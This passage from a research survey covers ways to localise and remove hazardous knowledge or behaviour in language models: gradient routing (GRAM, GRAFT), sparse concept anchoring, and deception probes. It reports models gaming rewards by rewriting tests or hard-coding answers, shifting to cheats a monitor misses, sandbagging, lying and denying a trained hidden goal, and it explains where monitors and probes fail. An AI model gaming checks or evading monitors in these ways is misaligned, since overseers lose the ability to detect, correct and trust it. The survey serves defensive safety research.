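Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Filtering followed almost the same trend. The ratio likely fell because small models gain mostly from general features of language, whereas larger ones also learn details that appear only in specialist text.

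The trend is in the gap between models of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without a virology module could therefore perform better on virology than a small model with one.

The scaling tests used accurate labels, so they don't show that absorption persists at 5 billion parameters. The team ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the team attributes to its training settings.

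Another open question is how to turn a GRAM model into a chat model. Instruction tuning trains a model on example conversations after pretraining. If the virology module is off during this stage, the model may not learn to use it in conversation. If it is on, the shared weights may learn virology from the conversations, or come to depend on the module. Later safety training could raise the same problems. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

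*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for removing much smaller units than whole subjects. Each source, such as an article, gets its own pseudo-random set of neurons from a common pool. The developer can leave a source's set off when the model runs, or permanently delete it by setting its weights to zero. Two sets can overlap, so deleting one could also remove a little of what the model learned from other sources. With 10,000 neurons in the pool and 100 per source, two sets would share one neuron on average.

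### GRAFT and hidden cheating

Behaviour raises a different problem from knowledge, because a model can learn to hide its behaviour from the people who label it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. If a programming task rewards any answer that passes a test, the model may learn to rewrite the test, which researchers call reward hacking.

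Developers can use a monitor, a program that flags suspected cheating, and penalise the flagged attempts. But this rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues showed this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), using simple questions about objects, such as the colour of a banana. An answer earned extra reward if it contained "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor recognised all of these except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

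Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), uses the monitor to choose where the model learns from an attempt, without changing the reward. It adds two adapters to every MLP block of a frozen model. The retain adapter will stay in the finished model, and the developer will delete the forget adapter. Suppose that an honest success and a successful cheat both earn 1, and a penalty lowers the reward for a flagged cheat to 0:

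| Attempt | Reward with a penalty | Reward with GRAFT | Adapters that learn under GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Flagged cheat | 0 | 1 | Forget |
| Unflagged cheat | 1 | 1 | Both |

A model that switches from flagged to unflagged cheating gains 1 under a penalty but nothing under GRAFT, so training with GRAFT doesn't favour cheats that the monitor misses. The monitor's mistakes can still do some harm, because an unflagged cheat changes the retain adapter too.

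GRAFT doubles the forget adapter's gradients on flagged attempts because the retain adapter learns nothing from them. Without the doubling, flagged attempts would have less total influence on the model than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

The reward calculation also needs adjusting. Training usually compares each attempt with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose two attempts flagged as cheating earn 1 each, an honest success earns 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The group average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter would learn mostly from the negative score. GRAFT averages only the unflagged attempts, which gives 0.5, so the honest attempts score +0.5 and −0.5. Ward and colleagues then divide by the spread of rewards across the whole group.

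### GRAFT on Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used a number puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return both its solution and the code that tests it. It received full reward if its solution passed its own test. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor recognised only tests that always pass.

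| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | About 26% |
| Both adapters, no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The last two rows describe models that had lost their forget adapter. Deleting half of the added neurons was clearly not enough without routing. The model trained with a penalty never used the cheat that the monitor could recognise. Instead, it removed the rule about reusing numbers, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

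With its forget adapter in place, the GRAFT model cheated on up to 38% of attempts by returning tests that always pass. Deleting the adapter removed nearly all the cheating and kept what the model had learned about the puzzle. On a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

GRAFT also trains the model in an anchor environment. Both adapters run together during the main training, so nothing ensures that the retain adapter works alone. In the anchor environment, only the retain adapter runs and is trained, on tasks where the model can't cheat. In this experiment, the tasks were LeetCode programming problems. Training on these problems alone only slightly improved the model at the puzzle, so they can't explain the main result.

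The anchor made no significant difference on the puzzle. In six simpler environments with a 135-million-parameter model, however, performance at the intended task without the anchor fell to near zero in two and below the starting model in a third. Developers may find it hard to build tasks that resemble the real ones and leave no way to cheat. In the six simpler environments, Ward and colleagues used the original tasks as the anchor and penalised the retain adapter for flagged cheats. This worked, but it put some pressure on the adapter to evade the monitor.

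### Why unflagged cheating disappeared

The puzzle result is weak evidence for absorption because the model hardly ever tried an unflagged cheat during training. The cheat it had already learned earned full reward, so training gave it no incentive to find another. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration.

They distinguish two other mechanisms. In the first, which they call inoculation, the forget adapter might already make unflagged cheats likely, so these attempts cause smaller updates. In the second, the adapter might take a larger share of each update, and they use "absorption" only for this. The earlier account by Cloud and colleagues covers both. In exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

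In some of the simpler environments, the model used unflagged cheats throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed them, so preempting exploration can't be the whole explanation.

An experiment with Qwen3-32B ruled it out in another way, using a fixed set of recorded programming attempts. Half the attempts involved cheating, but only a fifth of these had labels. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered attempts cheated about 30% of the time, and one trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. Each result comes from one training run.

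The forget adapter also increased cheating on some other tasks. On a different set of programming problems, the complete GRAFT model cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Deleting the adapter reduced this to 9.9%. The complete model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, a method it could not have practised on the puzzle. In four of five tests with less familiar prompts, however, it cheated about as often as the starting model. The adapter seems to have learned more than one specific way of cheating, but what it learned still seems tied to the style of its training tasks.

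Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail and did not measure how common such environments are in practice. When only half of the puzzle prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did equally well. This method adds a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts during training and removes the request afterwards.

### What counts as one place

Here, putting a hazard in "one place" means putting it in one known set of weights, which spans multiple layers in all of these methods. The 2024 virology test reserved 640 neurons across eight layers. Selective gradient masking reserves neurons and an attention head in every block, and GRAM and GRAFT add neurons to every MLP layer.

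Within that set, the knowledge may be highly redundant, with copies in many neurons and perhaps in several layers. Deleting the whole module is a deliberate common-cause failure that removes every copy in it at once, so the hazard is single-sourced at the level of modules.

Spreading the reserved weights through the network also makes sense because a transformer processes knowledge in stages across its layers. A module confined to one layer might store a fact while other layers learn to use it. Training would then tend to build part of the hazardous capability outside the module.

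### Where removal can fail

Hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. Anyone who understands how vaccines work knows some of what a weapon maker needs to know. In the Wikipedia test, filtering out only biology articles also made the model worse at neighbouring subjects. Gradient routing may reduce this loss, but it can't remove shared knowledge from one subject and keep it in the other. The model may also be able to infer some of the removed knowledge from what remains.

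Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues mostly report how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with a dangerous task. The models in the masking study were too small to give meaningful results on tests of weapons knowledge. Average loss could rise modestly while the model still retains one important procedure.

Deletion also doesn't stop someone from putting the knowledge back. The masked Wikipedia model relearned biology from 92 million tokens, which is a small amount for a well-equipped group. GRAM's resistance to relearning is less certain, because Roland and colleagues allowed only about 0.5 million tokens of retraining per subject. They expect more tokens to restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models. A user may also be able to avoid retraining by putting the missing information in the prompt.

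Switching a module off leaves its hazardous weights in place. This is adequate when users reach the model through the developer's servers, but anyone who stole all the weights could switch the module back on. A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the module first.

Errors in the labels are more serious when they follow a pattern. Suppose a classifier recognises virology in journal articles but misses laboratory advice on informal forums. If what the reserved part learned from the articles is little help in predicting the forum posts, it can't absorb them. In the numerical example, the shared part would learn 0.5 from such a post, as much as it would under filtering. Both pretraining studies tested absorption with random gaps in the labels, which are easier to handle because every missed text is similar to some of the labelled ones.

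In GRAFT's tests with monitors that had systematic blind spots, the forget adapter usually captured both the cheating the monitors flagged and the cheating they missed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this will fail when the flagged and unflagged cheats have too little in common. It also fails when the complete model cheats on every attempt, because the retain adapter then has no honest successes to learn from. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated even where cheating earned no reward, and it never learned to sort. A reward penalty worked slightly better in that version.

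Useful skills can also end up in the removable part. If a classifier mislabels harmless text as hazardous, only the reserved part learns from that text, and deleting the part removes what it learned. Under GRAFT, both adapters learn from honest attempts, so some of the skill may end up in the forget adapter.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found this kind of loss when it compared GRAFT with its own method on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models learned programming from examples that hard-coded the expected answers. GRAFT cut Gemma's hard-coding from 98.5% of held-out problems to 2.3%, but Gemma wrote correct code only 32% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% under the other methods. Qwen lost almost all its ability to write correct code.

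Training may not confine some behaviours to a removable part. In the same study, GRAFT greatly reduced harassment but barely changed sycophancy. OLMo endorsed users' wrong answers 14.9% of the time without any countermeasure and 14.2% with GRAFT. For Qwen the rates were 29.8% and 26.2%, though Africa and Holmes marked that GRAFT run as faulty. Agreement with a user may depend on the same features as ordinary helpfulness, which would make it hard to confine. The settings may also have been wrong for the task. One sound run on a model that was not very sycophantic to begin with is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

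## Fixing a concept to a chosen direction

Whereas gradient routing fixes in advance which weights will learn a hazard, sparse concept anchoring fixes which direction will represent a concept. Developers reserve a direction before training, pull a few labelled examples of the concept towards it, and can later remove the concept by removing the direction.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the method on a toy network that reproduces colours. Red stands in for a concept that a developer might want to remove. The network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and a decoder rebuilds the colour from those numbers alone. Any information about red therefore has to pass through this bottleneck.

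### The training terms

Let *x* be the input colour, *y* the rebuilt colour and *z* the encoder's output. The network rescales *z* to length 1:

*ẑ* = *z* / ‖*z*‖.

This normalisation is a fixed step in the network, not a term in the loss. It places every colour on the surface of a sphere, so colours can differ only in direction, and the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Let *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0) be the direction reserved for red. Training minimises a weighted sum of these terms:

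| Term | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖*x* − *y*‖² | Every colour |
| Separation | Average of (*ẑ*ᵢ · *ẑ*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ | Every pair of colours in a batch |
| Attraction to red's direction | 1 − *ẑ* · *v* | Colours labelled red |
| Repulsion from the axis | (*ẑ* · *v*)² | Every colour |
| Repulsion from the opposite direction | max(0, −*ẑ* · *v*) | Every colour |

The separation term stops colours from crowding together. It raises the similarity of each pair to a high power, so only very close pairs contribute much. Two colours with a similarity of 0.99 contribute about 0.37, while two with a similarity of 0.9 contribute about 0.00003.

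The labels were sparse and deliberately unreliable. Pure red received a label 8% of the time, and an orange with full red, half green and no blue received one about 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples (about 0.09%) had a red label. But the samples were drawn from only 512 colours, so the network trained on each colour about 188 times, and pure red had a label in about 15 of those. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that more complex concepts may need a larger share of labels.

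### What suppression does to a vector

Suppression subtracts the red direction from a colour's vector while the network runs, just as researchers remove a refusal direction from the residual stream. Let *c* = *ẑ* · *v* be the colour's cosine similarity to red. The vector splits into a part along *v* and a part *u* at right angles to it:

*ẑ* = *cv* + *u*.

Subtracting the part along *v* gives

*ẑ*′ = *ẑ* − *cv* = *u*.

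Since *ẑ* has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives *c*² + ‖*u*‖² = 1, so the remaining vector has length √(1 − *c*²). An orange at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.8, 0, 0), and a pure red at (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes the zero vector.

Suppression has moved the vector by a distance *c*. If the decoder is roughly linear, its output also moves by an amount proportional to *c*, and the squared error grows with the square of that amount:

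error(*c*) ≈ *c*² × error(1).

If pure red has an error of 0.28, a colour with a similarity of 0.5 should have an error of about 0.07, and one with a similarity of 0.1 an error of about 0.003.

The geometry doesn't determine error(1), which depends on what the decoder produces from a zero vector. Fraser and Wielopolski assumed middle grey, with every channel at 0.5. For pure red, whose channels are (1, 0, 0), the mean squared error would then be

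⅓ × [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25.

The measured error was 0.28, and the network rebuilt red as dark grey. The paper calls 0.25 a theoretical bound, but the measured error exceeded it, so it is better described as an estimate.

Suppression had no measurable effect on lime, cyan, purple or the greys. Across the test colours, the error closely followed the square of similarity to red (*R*² = 0.99 in the reported model, and 0.95 on average over 60 training runs). This similarity comes from hue, saturation and brightness instead of from *c*, so the close fit also supports the claim that training had arranged the colours sensibly around red.

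### Why deletion needs repulsion

Like other steering, suppression is reversible. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights that write to the red axis or read from it. In a model trained without the repulsion terms, this removed red but did as much damage to cyan.

Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had placed it towards the other end of the same axis. Nothing discouraged this, because the attraction term applies only to colours labelled red. Suppression had not affected cyan because it acted only on vectors within 90 degrees of red, as the code for *Experiment 2.4.1* shows. Zeroing the axis, however, removes both the red and cyan ends.

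The repulsion terms clear the axis for red, but one of them also pushes red away, so their weights have to change during training. Repulsion starts strong and fades to almost nothing by the halfway point, while attraction takes over and pulls red into the empty space. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments.

The table shows how much each intervention raised the error, from a starting value of 0.00.

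| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Deletion, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deletion has a different predicted error from suppression because it happens before normalisation. If the encoder's output for a red is (3, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), deletion leaves (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), which normalisation scales up to about (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). The decoder then receives an ordinary vector that represents some other colour. If that colour is random, the expected squared error is ⅓ in each channel, close to the measured 0.34.

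The stretching also makes deletion less predictable, because tiny leftover numbers determine where red ends up. Across 60 runs, the *R*² between error and a power of similarity to red averaged 0.86 for deletion. Its standard deviation was 0.15 for deletion and 0.02 for suppression. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski reported the most selective of the runs with the best trade-offs, so the table shows what the method can achieve in a good run. Repulsion probably explains why cyan survived, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the models with repulsion also had different hidden layers and five numbers in the bottleneck instead of four.

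Fraser later reported in updates on the Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring* that choosing a fixed target for the deleted colours solved the problem of variation between runs.

### Completeness and exclusivity

A developer can cleanly delete a concept from one place only if the whole concept lies there (completeness) and nothing else does (exclusivity). Without completeness, part of the concept survives the deletion, and without exclusivity, the deletion damages something else, as it did with cyan.

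Normalisation makes completeness easy to check at the bottleneck. A red with similarity *c* to its axis has a remainder of length √(1 − *c*²) off that axis, so even a similarity of 0.95 leaves a remainder of 0.31. After the axis is deleted, normalisation stretches this remainder back to length 1. If no other colour uses the remainder's direction, a retrained decoder might learn to turn it back into red.

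Fraser and Wielopolski warn that deletion may leave traces that help someone recover the concept, but they did not retrain their models to test this. Their measurements are good evidence of exclusivity because they include the other colours. The evidence of completeness is weaker because it shows only that the existing decoder no longer produces red.

Completeness is also the main advantage the method is meant to have over searching a finished model. Fraser argues on the Manifund page that such a search can miss some of a concept's redundant directions. In the autoencoder, if red lies fully along its axis, the bottleneck has no room for a second copy. A language model's activations carry grammar, context and many concepts at once, so no single concept can fill them. The attraction term would reward putting the concept in the chosen place, but it wouldn't penalise another copy in a different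 layer.

Some concepts also need more than one direction. Hues, for example, form a circle, which doesn't fit on a line. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained another model that confined vivid colours to two axes. Deleting both axes raised the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but didn't change it for black, grey and white. For concepts of unknown shape, the follow-up post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* proposes reserving more dimensions than the concept is likely to need, but describes this as speculative.

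### The dispute over shaping representations

Using a model's internals in its training is controversial, because the model may learn to hide what the developer wants to see. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A penalty on a probe's readings can favour deception that the probe misses, just as a reward penalty can favour cheating that a monitor misses. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that such concealment emerged in a realistic programming environment where models could cheat by hard-coding answers to tests.

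*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring never penalises a model for representing a concept, and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. This is fair for the anchoring stage, since the attraction loss falls when labelled examples become easier to read. But if a developer later penalised activity along an anchored deception direction, training would again reward the model for representing deception elsewhere.

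The wider dispute intensified in February 2026, after Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed using interpretability to steer training. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) defended such research. He argued that gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance, so a model is unlikely to learn to evade an intervention if the intended behaviour is easier to learn. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* provides some support for this. Its method ablates unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to do the task without them, and it clearly outperformed the alternatives on two tasks.

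Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones, because repeated retraining could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. An anchor is closer to a frozen probe, since its direction never changes. Byrnes thinks training on internals is safer if the training signal can't directly change the representation that the tool reads. Anchoring does change that representation directly, so any argument that it is safe has to depend on which way training pushes the representation.

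Some of Nanda's critics argued that developers need a detector they don't use in training. Otherwise, when a bad signal disappears, developers can't tell whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden. For the same reason, a developer who fixes deception to a chosen direction would still need separate probes to check that the network doesn't also represent it elsewhere.

### Bypass and the first transformer tests

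A transformer has many more routes for information than the colour autoencoder. If a developer removes the red direction at the last token of "red + blue =", an attention head in a later layer could still copy "red" from the first token. If the developer removes the direction in only one layer, information written earlier along another direction could also pass through that layer in the residual stream. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge both routes and leave open whether anchoring can resist them.

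Guide Labs has tried to close one such route by changing the architecture. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes models in which the final hidden state can't reach the output directly. The model first has to rebuild that state as a combination of concept directions, which are model parameters. However, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, the model discovers some of these concepts without labels, and some of those might carry a copy of a concept that the developer has suppressed.

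Fraser began testing anchoring in transformers in July 2026. The models had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and learned to complete colour equations such as "red + blue = purple". Labels applied to whole equations and didn't show which token was red, just as labelling a paragraph deceptive wouldn't show which words made it so. Attraction alone pulled all the colours towards the anchor. Adding repulsion kept unrelated colours nearly at right angles to it, and modifying the attraction term made it possible to identify the red token without a label for that token. Colour-mixing accuracy was essentially unchanged.

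These six experiments show that anchoring can position a concept in a small transformer. Fraser had not yet tried suppressing or deleting the concept when he reported them, around August 2026, so they don't show that it can be removed, and the bypass problem remains untested. A planned experiment will check whether suppression can stop a model from completing equations while leaving it able to judge whether a completed equation is true. For a hazard, this would mean that the model could recognise a behaviour but not produce it.

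It is also unknown how much computation the method would need at larger scale. The extra terms add little computation to each training step, but the autoencoder needed a lot of training for such a simple task, and each anchored concept adds terms that may compete with the others. In the transformer tests, Fraser could halve the training and drop the schedule for attraction, but still needed to vary the strength of repulsion over time.

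Jesse Hoogland, who previously employed Fraser and recommended the project to a funder, wrote on the Manifund page that one of his main reservations was whether the approach would transfer to realistic settings. He advised spending more time on small language models and showing simpler interventions there before attempting a concept as abstract as deception.

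## Reading and steering a feature with one source or several

Anchoring is meant to give developers one direction for both detecting and controlling a concept. In models trained in the ordinary way, the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best controls it.

Suppose two numbers in the residual stream both rise by 1, on average, when a model is about to lie. The first also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, and the second with a standard deviation of 3. A later layer uses only the second number to determine whether the model lies. The best linear probe relies mostly on the first number, because it is less noisy, but steering that number doesn't change whether the model lies.

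| Direction (length 1) | Signal-to-noise ratio as a probe | Change in the second number when steering with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.99, 0.11) | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The mean difference, Δμ, is the average activation for lies minus the average for honest answers. Refusal directions are also calculated as a difference of means. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how activations vary within each group. If both groups have normal distributions with the same Σ, the best probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ.

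Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved gradually from one direction to the other using

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ favours the probe, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness and sentiment worked best nearer the mean difference. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

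Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated invented names from real ones in a set of 100 questions, but steering with the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Another detector, built from the model's output vocabulary, was also nearly perfect and lay almost at right angles to the mean difference. Steering with it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, so the title's "failed control" doesn't apply to every detector. For output format, a single direction was enough both to detect whether the model would wrap its output in code-block markers and, when added, to stop it from doing so.

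The best token position for reading a feature can also differ from the best position for steering it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), a probe at the last prompt token barely detected lies that Llama 3.1 70B went on to tell without being instructed to. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, compared with 93% for a probe on the answer tokens. Yet the most effective steering directions came from the last prompt token. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't locate the source of a behaviour, and the position that gives the best steering directions may be a poor place for a monitor.

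### What several readings add

If a feature has several readable copies, averaging them gives a better monitor. Let each of *k* probes have the same signal *s*, the gap between its average scores for lies and for honest answers, and noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise in any two probes has correlation ρ, their average still has signal *s*, but its noise variance is

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*.

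The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows by a factor of

√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)).

| Number of probes | Gain, ρ = 0 | Gain, ρ = 0.5 | Gain, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

A probe with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and Gaussian noise scores a random lie above a random honest answer 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76). Averaging four such probes raises the AUC to 0.92 if their noise is independent, but only to 0.81 if the noise has a pairwise correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of ρ, adding probes can't improve the signal-to-noise ratio by more than a factor of 1/√ρ, much as common-cause failures limit the value of extra copies. Probes at neighbouring layers may have a high ρ because the residual stream carries the same random variation from one layer to the next.

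The formula assumes that every probe reads a signal present in every lie. Suppose half of a model's lies activate one representation and half activate another, and developers know only about the first. A probe that catches 90% of the lies in the first half catches about 45% of all lies. Adding more probes for the first representation can raise that to about 50%, but they will still miss the other half. Reading known copies makes a monitor more accurate, but the monitor can still miss lies that activate an unknown copy, and its training data does not reveal this gap.

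### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Tests of deception probes show such gaps. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral Small 24B with examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUC of an ordinary linear probe at two depths. The last column comes from a probe that was trained on half of each test set and used the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception.

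| Kind of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

No single depth was best for every kind of lie. An AUC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe scored honest answers above lies 87% of the time. Reversing the scores would fix this, but a developer would have to know in advance which lies required it. The last column shows that the model contained a readable signal in every case, so the failures came mostly from how the probe was trained.

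*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUC of 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its account of insider trading, 0.706 on its initial report of the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each of these three cases reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively.

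They then split the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which those activations varied most. When they used labelled examples from the target to choose components, 8 to 15 were enough for a probe trained on role-playing to work well elsewhere. The original probe had relied on other components that did not transfer. A language model could pick useful components from their descriptions, without target data. Its choices closed 78% of the gap on the initial reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

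Specialised probes are another way to improve coverage. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets. A generic probe had an average AUC of 0.689, the best single alternative had 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the team made those choices after seeing the results. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases.

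Many of the specialised probes overlapped. In one group of six, the correlations between scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. If their noise had a correlation of 0.9, averaging all six would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 4%. But the scores contain signal as well as noise, so the noise may be less correlated than the scores. Probes from different groups are more likely to add coverage.

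A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at a useful alarm threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements reached an AUC of 0.979 on the actions of Gemini agents. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. The probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so it measured how GLM represented the text, not what Gemini represented when it lied.

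### Probes that combine layers

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining layers helps. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labelled for false statements and read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of each model's depth. Some probes read one layer each, and the team averaged their scores. Others read all six layers jointly, so they could use combinations of information across layers that are unavailable to a single-layer probe.

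The main test used agents told to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. On the large model Kimi K3, the averaged linear probes had an AUC of 0.89 and the joint probes had 0.98. Averaging more flexible single-layer probes gave 0.94, so part of the improvement came from flexibility. The joint probes also read many tokens while the averaged ones read only the last, so the contribution of the extra layers is unclear. On the other larger models, the AUCs of all the methods were within 0.05 of each other.

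Even a good combined probe can miss a feature that is inactive in a particular context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. A combined probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that context. If so, there was no active signal to find, and reading more layers would not have helped.

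### How many directions hold a concept

Another way to look for extra copies of a concept is to erase it repeatedly. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until the probes do no better than guessing.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied INLP to models that argued for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Erasing the difference between the two took about 20 rounds in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14B Qwen model and a 7B DeepSeek model. Moustafa and colleagues also found that projection removed only part of the deception signal. On false identities, for example, INLP reduced the AUC in the deeper layer from 0.84 to 0.82.

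A hundred rounds do not mean a hundred copies. In the two-number example, the best probe points along (0.99, 0.11). After INLP removes that direction, only (−0.11, 0.99) is left, and the averages for lies and honest answers still differ by

−0.11 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.88.

A new probe can detect this difference, so INLP needs a second round. Removing the mean difference instead leaves only the direction (0.71, −0.71), along which the two averages are equal, so one round is enough.

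LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this fact. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe trained in the usual way can do better than ignoring the activations. LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible average change. For a concept with two values, let *w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ be the best probe and *m* the average of all activations. LEACE then replaces each activation *x* with

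*x* − [*w* · (*x* − *m*) / (*w* · Δμ)] Δμ.

This erasure method reads the concept with the best probe and removes it along the mean difference, so it uses both directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared. In a real model, Σ and Δμ are estimates, so the erasure is exact only for the examples used to calculate them.

The number of rounds INLP needs therefore depends on the method and the data as well as on the model. Even perfect linear erasure doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe could still read the concept, whether the concept survives in another layer, whether other kinds of lie use a different direction, or whether the model's behaviour depended on what was removed.

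### Disagreement as a sign of damage

Copies that normally agree could reveal damage when they stop agreeing. Suppose two probes each have signal *s* = 2σ, and a fault removes the signal from one of them. On a harmful request, the expected difference between their scores changes from 0 to 2σ. The normal variation in this difference has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With independent noise this is about 1.41σ, so the change is 1.4 standard deviations and would be hard to notice on a single request. With ρ = 0.9 it is about 0.45σ, so the same change is 4.5 standard deviations. Correlated noise therefore makes a broken probe easier to spot, although it also reduces the benefit of averaging extra probes.

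A check that compares probe readings from two copies of a safety feature would miss common-cause failures, because copies that fail together can still give matching readings. It would also miss damage to a part that neither probe reads. If the copies respond to somewhat different requests, their readings will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong.

No published work seems to have tested whether disagreement between copies of a safety feature is a sign of damage. The closest method, from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), samples many plausible versions of a classifier's last layer and measures how far their predictions differ from the original's. It raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high on new data compared with familiar data. This method detects a harmful change in the inputs, whereas a damage check would have to detect a change in the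 network.

### Steering when a feature has several sources

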